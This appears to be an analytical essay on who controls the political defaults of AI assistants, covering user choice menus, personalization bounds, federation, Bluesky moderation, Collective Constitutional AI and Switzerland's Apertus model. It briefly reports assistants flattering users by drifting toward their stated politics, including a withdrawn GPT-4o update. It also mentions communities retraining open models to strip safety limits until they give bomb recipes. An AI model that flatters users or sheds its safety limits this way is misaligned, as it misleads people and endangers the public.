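Controlled studies show that defaults can influence choices people take seriously. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked Americans online whether they would be organ donors. 42 percent agreed when they had to opt in, 82 percent agreed when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79 percent agreed when there was no default. So keeping the opt-in default didn't always reflect a preference, since many people would have chosen differently if the form had made them choose.

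The most relevant commercial case is probably Google's. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Those payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80 percent of searches, although Google dominated almost everywhere else. That figure exaggerates the effect of the default, because some Edge users must prefer Bing and people who strongly prefer Google may have left for Chrome. The difference is still striking, given that users can change the default in a minute.

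Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested the same question in a 2025 field experiment. A choice screen that made Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, because people picked what they already knew. But when the researchers paid people to try Bing for two weeks, about a third preferred to keep it. When they switched people's default to Bing, many didn't bother to switch back.

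All this evidence about settings is indirect. Someone who finds an answer about abortion insulting has a stronger motive to make a change than someone whose search engine is slightly worse. Switching assistants is also easy. The writer Rutger Bregman, quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of leaving ChatGPT at "essentially zero". But people also thought switching search engines was easy, and they at least knew they were using Google. Most people don't know what an assistant has left out of an answer on voter ID, so they may never feel the need to change a setting.

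### A menu of political viewpoints

Andrew Hall proposes making the choice much more visible. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he imagines someone asking whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, and then what they personally should think. The assistant could infer from their past conversations that they care about trans inclusion and give them the best case against restrictions. They would probably like the answer, but they might not learn that several European countries have tightened their guidelines, or realize that the assistant had picked a side for them.

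Hall would rather have users choose from a list of labeled viewpoints than have the assistant guess what they want, mainly because guesses about politics are unreliable. A person asking about immigration may be angry, undecided or testing the assistant, and a model that guesses what they want to hear will drift toward agreeing with them. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days. Hall also thinks people will become suspicious once they find out about hidden guessing, as they did with social media feeds.

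The audits support the point about guessing. Törnberg and Schimmel found that six models moved to the right of center when a user claimed to be a conservative Republican. A student preparing for a debate, or a reporter trying to understand the other party, could easily give an assistant the wrong impression of their politics.

Hall built a rough version of the menu as a web app. It first gives a neutral answer, using instructions he adapted from the companies' own prompts, and then lets the user pick a viewpoint such as libertarian or MAGA. He sketches three ways to put something similar into a real assistant:

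- After a normal answer, the assistant invites the user to see a deeper analysis from a particular viewpoint. This is the least annoying design, but people may ignore the invitation.
- The assistant shows answers from different viewpoints side by side. Nobody can miss the disagreement, but there is more to read, and someone has to choose which viewpoints to show.
- The user picks a viewpoint before asking anything. The choice is explicit, but it's a nuisance for the many people who came for help with a recipe, and they may forget what they picked.

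The research on defaults suggests that few people would accept the invitation, and that many people who had to choose in advance would pick whatever seemed most familiar, which might well be the neutral option. Side-by-side answers have the advantage of not depending on anyone changing a setting. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* also favors showing several personas at once, but notes that researchers have mostly tested such systems with automated scores and expert ratings, not with ordinary users.

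The menu fits the federal order on "woke AI", which exempts partisan judgments that a user asks for. Hall cites that exception as a reason for companies to build the menu. He discloses consulting income from Meta, which has its own assistant, and from the crypto arm of the investment firm a16z.

### Flattery, minors and the bounds

The most obvious objection is that an assistant can flatter people by matching a viewpoint they declare just as well as by matching one it guesses. A progressive who picks the progressive persona will hear mostly what they already believe, and Hall concedes that people could end up in echo chambers. His research with Westwood and Grimmer is somewhat reassuring, because although Democrats liked left-leaning answers more than Republicans did, and Republicans liked right-leaning answers more than Democrats did, both groups liked neutral answers best. *Beyond the Monolithic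 Interface* cites less reassuring work, in which people trusted overly agreeable models more and rated them higher. Hall's app gives the neutral answer first, which at least ensures that users see it.

Minors are a harder case. Gottfried and colleagues note that looking up information is one of teenagers' main uses of chatbots. A 14-year-old could choose the viewpoint, a parent could choose it for them, or the company could remove the menu from teenagers' accounts. Each option will offend somebody. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents turn off features such as memory and voice but have no political setting. Adding one would let parents block views they dislike, including views their child was looking for. Many adults who don't mind what a neighbor's assistant says would mind what their child's says, so e may be highest for minors.

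In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed dividing control over customization among the law, companies and users. The law would set restrictions that no company or user could remove. Each company would add its own limits and requirements within the law, and users could tailor the assistant as they liked within both sets of limits. The researchers worried that unlimited personalization would reinforce people's biases and polarize society, but they also valued the freedom personalization gives people whom a single default serves badly.

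People broadly agree on some bounds. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 73 percent of Americans said AI tools shouldn't be allowed to recommend how people vote, and only 8 percent said they should. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 59 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. But a rule against voting advice would have stopped Claude from helping Mia Taylor, who asked for it openly and knew what she wanted. A majority can also support a bound because it dislikes what a minority would do without one.

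The menu of personas needs limits. Hall suggests letting political groups write the personas, opening a marketplace to anyone, or having companies write them from the published work of well-known politicians. One reader of his proposal asked for an old-school Republican, a social democrat and a Green. If there is room for only one conservative persona, conservative factions will fight over who writes it. A marketplace avoids that, but the company still has to rank the entries, and the top one becomes a sort of default.

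So customization can move the contest from the default to the limits on customization. Kirk and colleagues would have the law set the outermost limits, so a single political victory could change them for every provider. That is much safer if the limits stay narrow and concern things like bomb-making. If they expand to cover "harmful" or "woke" opinions, the winner can control other people's customized assistants as well as the default.

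### What this does to the prize

In the contest model, the prize is V[(1 − a) + ea], where a is the share of users who avoid the default. Nobody has measured a for politics, so the best available substitute is a range. At the low end, fewer than 1 percent of free ChatGPT users selected a reasoning model, and the boycott may have cost OpenAI 0.4 percent of its individual subscribers. The figures for Word users and Plus subscribers suggest something nearer 5 percent. For a generous upper figure, take the 20 percent or so of searches on Edge that didn't go to Bing. With V = 100, the prize is:

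| Share who avoid the default (a) | Camps ignore others' assistants (e = 0) | e = 0.5 | Camps care equally about everyone's (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 5% | 95 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 90 | 100 |

Total effort is half the prize. If 5 percent of users avoid the default and e = 0.5, total effort falls from 50 to 48.75, a drop of only 2.5 percent. To cut effort in half, half of all users would have to avoid the default, and the camps would have to stop caring about those users' assistants.

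The true effect may be even smaller, because people who change political settings probably have strong views already, while undecided voters, whom the camps most want to reach, are likely to keep the default. It could also be larger, because the formula leaves out the comfort of knowing that you could change an assistant. That comfort could lower V even for people who never change a setting, and the surveys don't measure it.

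Because so few people opt out, how much the camps care about customized assistants has little effect on the prize. If 5 percent opt out, moving e from 0 to 1 changes the prize by only 5. Protecting users' settings from the winner is still worthwhile for the people who use them, but it won't calm a fight over the other 95 percent.

Only the quiet personalization that Hall argues against could raise *a* quickly. If an assistant guessed everyone's politics and adjusted its answers, almost nobody would get the shared default, even if no one opened a menu. Winning that default would then be worth little, unless the winner could also control how the assistant guesses.

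## Federation, open models and publicly run assistants

Settings change only one person's assistant, and few people use them. Federation would let a group make the change once for all its members. A church, a union or a city could run its own version of an assistant, and everyone who used that version would get the group's default on voter ID without changing any settings. But people would still have to join, and somebody would have to supply the model.

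### Four ways to divide control

| Arrangement | Who sets the defaults | What stays central |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model with community value layers | Each community, by writing principles or rating answers | Base training, most of the computing power, and any limits the developer keeps |
| Independent hosts of an open-weight model | Whoever runs the copy | Base training, but not safety limits, which a host can train away |
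| Middleware between user and model | The group or company whose middleware the user picks | The model, access to it and its hard limits |
| National or public model | The public body that builds it | Training, computing power and the original safety limits |

A value layer is extra training on top of a general model. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, argues that companies control their models' political answers mainly through this layer, and that other people can afford to redo it. Newer methods adjust only a small part of the model, which costs far less than training from scratch. One of Peter's examples is a coalition of doctors that runs its own model to answer questions about vaccines.

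*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nobody can give meaningful input on the enormous amount of text used in base training, so public input is more useful later in the process. According to *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), even artists' cooperatives and trusts, which have worked out how to govern the storage and circulation of creative work, have not worked out how to govern what models learn from it.

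A community also has to express its values in a form that a model can use. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether language models could predict which comments members of 15 online communities would approve of, and found that they struggled. A group probably can't get a faithful assistant just by handing over its message archive. Its members would have to agree on their principles and write them down.

Independent hosts can modify an open model without anyone's permission. Soon after DeepSeek released a model with open weights, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to remove its censorship.

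Middleware is the least independent of the four. It could add instructions to a user's question, or ask two assistants and combine their answers. Hall's menu of political viewpoints works roughly this way. But the company that owns the model can raise the price or cut off access, and middleware can't restore an argument the model left out unless it gets that argument elsewhere.

### What happened on social media

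No federated assistant has enough users to study, so the nearest evidence comes from social media, where the middleware idea began. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed that platforms hand content moderation to competing outside companies, with each user choosing one. Stanford HAI's *Middleware could give consumers choices over what they see online* quotes Fukuyama's view that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress. The proposal depended on those companies giving middleware access to their platforms, which *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (2024) says held it back for years, until Mastodon and Bluesky offered an alternative.

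Mastodon is free software for running a small social network that exchanges posts with others. It had roughly 800,000 monthly active users in early 2026. The people who run each server write its rules and can block any other server entirely. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) collected 7,445 publicly listed server blocks on Mastodon and a similar network from April 2021 to May 2022. A block on Mastodon deletes the connections between people on the two servers, usually without notifying them directly. Mastodon's developers couldn't stop Gab from adopting the software in 2019, because anyone may use the code, but many servers blocked Gab.

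On Mastodon, disputes moved to the server level, but some of the decisions then became concentrated again. Judging thousands of servers is a lot of work for volunteers, and *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) reports that a few shared blocklists have spread widely. Moderators who adopt one rely on a stranger's opinion of communities they may never have looked at.

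Assistants run by different groups would avoid some of the friction of federated social networks, because users wouldn't encounter another group's assistant the way they encounter another server's posts in their feeds.

Bluesky lets users combine several moderation services, called "labelers". Anyone can run a labeler, which attaches tags such as "rude" or "spam" to posts. Users decide which labelers to follow and whether to hide the tagged posts. Community labelers became possible in March 2024, and there were 62 by May 1, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024).

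But Bluesky kept control of the default, because its own labeler applies to everyone who signs up, while users have to seek out the others (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*). Bluesky says in its technical documentation that it hardcodes its in-house moderation into its app, though other apps on the network can choose differently. Outsiders can't tell how many people follow a community labeler, because subscriptions aren't public.

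Public hosting figures show little movement away from Bluesky's own servers. According to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026), Bluesky had 2.74 million active accounts and 138,076 new ones in the week of November 9–15, 2026. Of the new accounts, 4,357, or 3.2 percent, signed up with an independent host. More than a third of those came through a service that connects Mastodon accounts to Bluesky, and without them the share is 2 percent. Moving to another host also doesn't change the moderation by itself, since an account there works in Bluesky's app like any other.

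Cost may be part of the reason. In *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input*, Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025) told the company that some of the work of distributed moderation is expensive enough to hold it back.

Users still mostly took disputes about the rules to Bluesky itself. The company received more than 14,000 submissions when it rewrote its guidelines in 2025 (Bluesky, 2026). In December 2024, thousands of users had signed a petition asking it to ban the journalist Jesse Singal because they objected to his writing about medical care for transgender minors. Any of them could have blocked him with two clicks, but they also wanted him removed from other people's feeds, which in the contest model means that e was well above zero.

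Complaints about posts on Bluesky, measured per thousand monthly users, fell by about half between January and December 2025, but user choice probably wasn't the cause. Bluesky credits part of the drop to clearing a backlog and hiring staff to deal with spam. Daily reports of antisocial behavior fell by 79 percent after the company changed the default for everyone who used its app, hiding toxic replies behind an extra click.

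Governments also knew whom to contact. Legal requests to Bluesky rose from 238 in 2024 to 1,470 in 2025, though most were for user data, not removals. The company runs special labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national law, and users connecting from those countries can't change the settings. Singh and colleagues found only 115 labels from these labelers, 31 of them from the Turkish one. But a government that wants more removals can already ask Bluesky for them.

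### Letting the public write a model's values

The best-known attempt to have ordinary people write a model's rules is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, and gave them 21 examples to start with. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, which left 275 statements.

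Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one about half the size of the other. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. The cutoff was 0.723, which takes about 85 percent agreement in both groups, so a statement could be popular overall and still be dropped. If 90 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about 72 percent of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

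*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is too strong, because the scoring protects the smaller of the two groups. But it is right about minorities within a group, such as the Muslims in Masley's imaginary town, who would lose this vote too. If 5 percent of each group rejected a principle and everyone else agreed with it, the principle would score 0.90 and pass easily.

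Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and did equally well at language and math. On contentious topics it tended to recast the question in a positive light instead of refusing. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely it followed its principles.

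When Anthropic announced the experiment, it reported that the two models expressed similar political views on a test drawn from American opinion surveys. This is the most relevant result for a fight over defaults, and it isn't surprising, because a rule that requires 85 percent agreement from both groups discards whatever divides them. The rule can produce an instruction to be balanced on voter ID, but it can't settle which arguments a balanced answer should include.

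*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attempt from Switzerland, an open model whose developers wrote an 11-article Swiss AI Charter drawing on national traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. They then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Of those with an opinion, 93 to 99 percent agreed, depending on the article.

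Those figures are high partly because the articles are hard to oppose. One is about giving clear, accurate answers, and another about preventing harm. The residents also approved a text that researchers had written, whereas the Americans had proposed their own. Residents ranked "Resolving Value Conflicts" among the less important articles, though it is probably the most important one for a question like voter ID. The developers plan to open the charter to wider participation.

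The survey measured agreement with the charter, not its effect on answers. To apply the charter, the developers had several models answer controversial questions. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then rated each answer against the charter from 1 to 9 and compared the best five in pairs. Training made Apertus more likely to write answers like those that scored highest. For ordinary topics, the developers used a scoring model built on Meta's Llama. Foreign models therefore made many of the judgments about which answers met the Swiss principles.

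### A public model in use

Apertus is the clearest working example of a public assistant model. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center build it. Its training data and code are public along with its weights, so outsiders can check what went into it and train their own versions.

According to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve a whole city or sit unused on a disk. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models, including one that AI Singapore adapted for Southeast Asian languages. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate official documents, and the news site Bajour uses it to search years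 of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradicted themselves.

Apertus still has far fewer users than ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion a week, and its developers say they aren't trying to compete. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus and likes it for translation, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is better at reasoning but still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks.

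The digital agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about Zurich. Although the agency has tried the Swiss model Apertus in it, Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that the live service runs on a model from OpenAI, an American company. Liip found Apertus 1.5 more useful than the previous version, but still behind commercial models, including at sticking to its sources.

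The best open-weight models, mostly from Chinese companies, trail the best closed ones by months and are much closer to the frontier than Apertus. A community that wants its own assistant can therefore start from one of these very capable models, or from a weaker one that lets it inspect the training data.

Setting out both sides of the voter ID debate takes little ability, so a model two years behind the leading ones can do it. But like the openly partisan assistants, a public model that is worse at everyday work will probably reach few voters, however fair its political answers are.

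Public ownership also leaves open who should choose the defaults. A US version of Apertus would belong to an administration that half the country had voted against, and most Americans in both parties have little confidence in the government even to regulate AI. Open weights offer some protection, since a group that disliked a new government's changes could keep running the old version.

### What the versions would still share

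Every community that builds on the same base model inherits what it learned in base training, which Peter concedes "already shapes much" of what a model produces. Gab's conservative chatbot gives reason to worry about this, since it still gave many left-only answers in the Post's test. The best reply is Potter and colleagues' finding that models lean more strongly after instruction tuning than before it. If much of the slant enters during later training, communities that control that stage can remove some of it or add their own. They would have to test the result with open-ended questions, not just a quiz.

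Hosting can also become concentrated. Public AI, a nonprofit that offers Apertus to the public, lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners. Of the 62 early Bluesky labelers, 40 ran on cloud services or behind an intermediary's servers. Concentrated hosting is less serious than having one company write all the defaults, because a cloud company doesn't normally care what an assistant says about voter ID. But a cloud company can cut off a service entirely, as Amazon did in January 2021 to Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Open weights make it easier for a group to move its assistant to another host, if one will accept the group and the group can pay.

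Limits on dangerous uses are harder to leave to each host. Peter notes that online communities annoyed by refusals quickly retrained open models until the models would give out bomb recipes. A federation that wanted to prevent this would need a rule that applied to every host and a body to enforce it. Whoever controlled that rule could affect every version at once.

The contest model gives a rough estimate of how much federation could reduce the effort camps spend fighting. Suppose the camps' stakes total 100, and the shared base and common limits account for 30 of that. If each community is like-minded and outsiders can't interfere, the camps fight only over the 30, and total effort falls from 50 to 15. If the common limits expand until the shared part is worth 80, effort rises to 40.

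The reduction in effort also disappears if each community is as divided as the country. Members then fight over their own community's version, and because the smaller prizes add up to the same total, effort stays at 50. A union with members in both parties, for example, would have to settle its own default on voter ID. Federation therefore lowers the stakes only to the extent that people sort themselves into like-minded groups, and the general public has hardly sorted itself by assistant so far.

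Bluesky's record offers some hope that common limits can stay narrow. By the company's count, 81 percent of its takedowns in 2025 were for spam, impersonation and similar deception, which few people in either party defend. But Singh and colleagues found that among the posts Bluesky removed, the most common kind wished death on political leaders. Most people would accept a rule against that too, but they would disagree about whether a particular joke about a president broke it.
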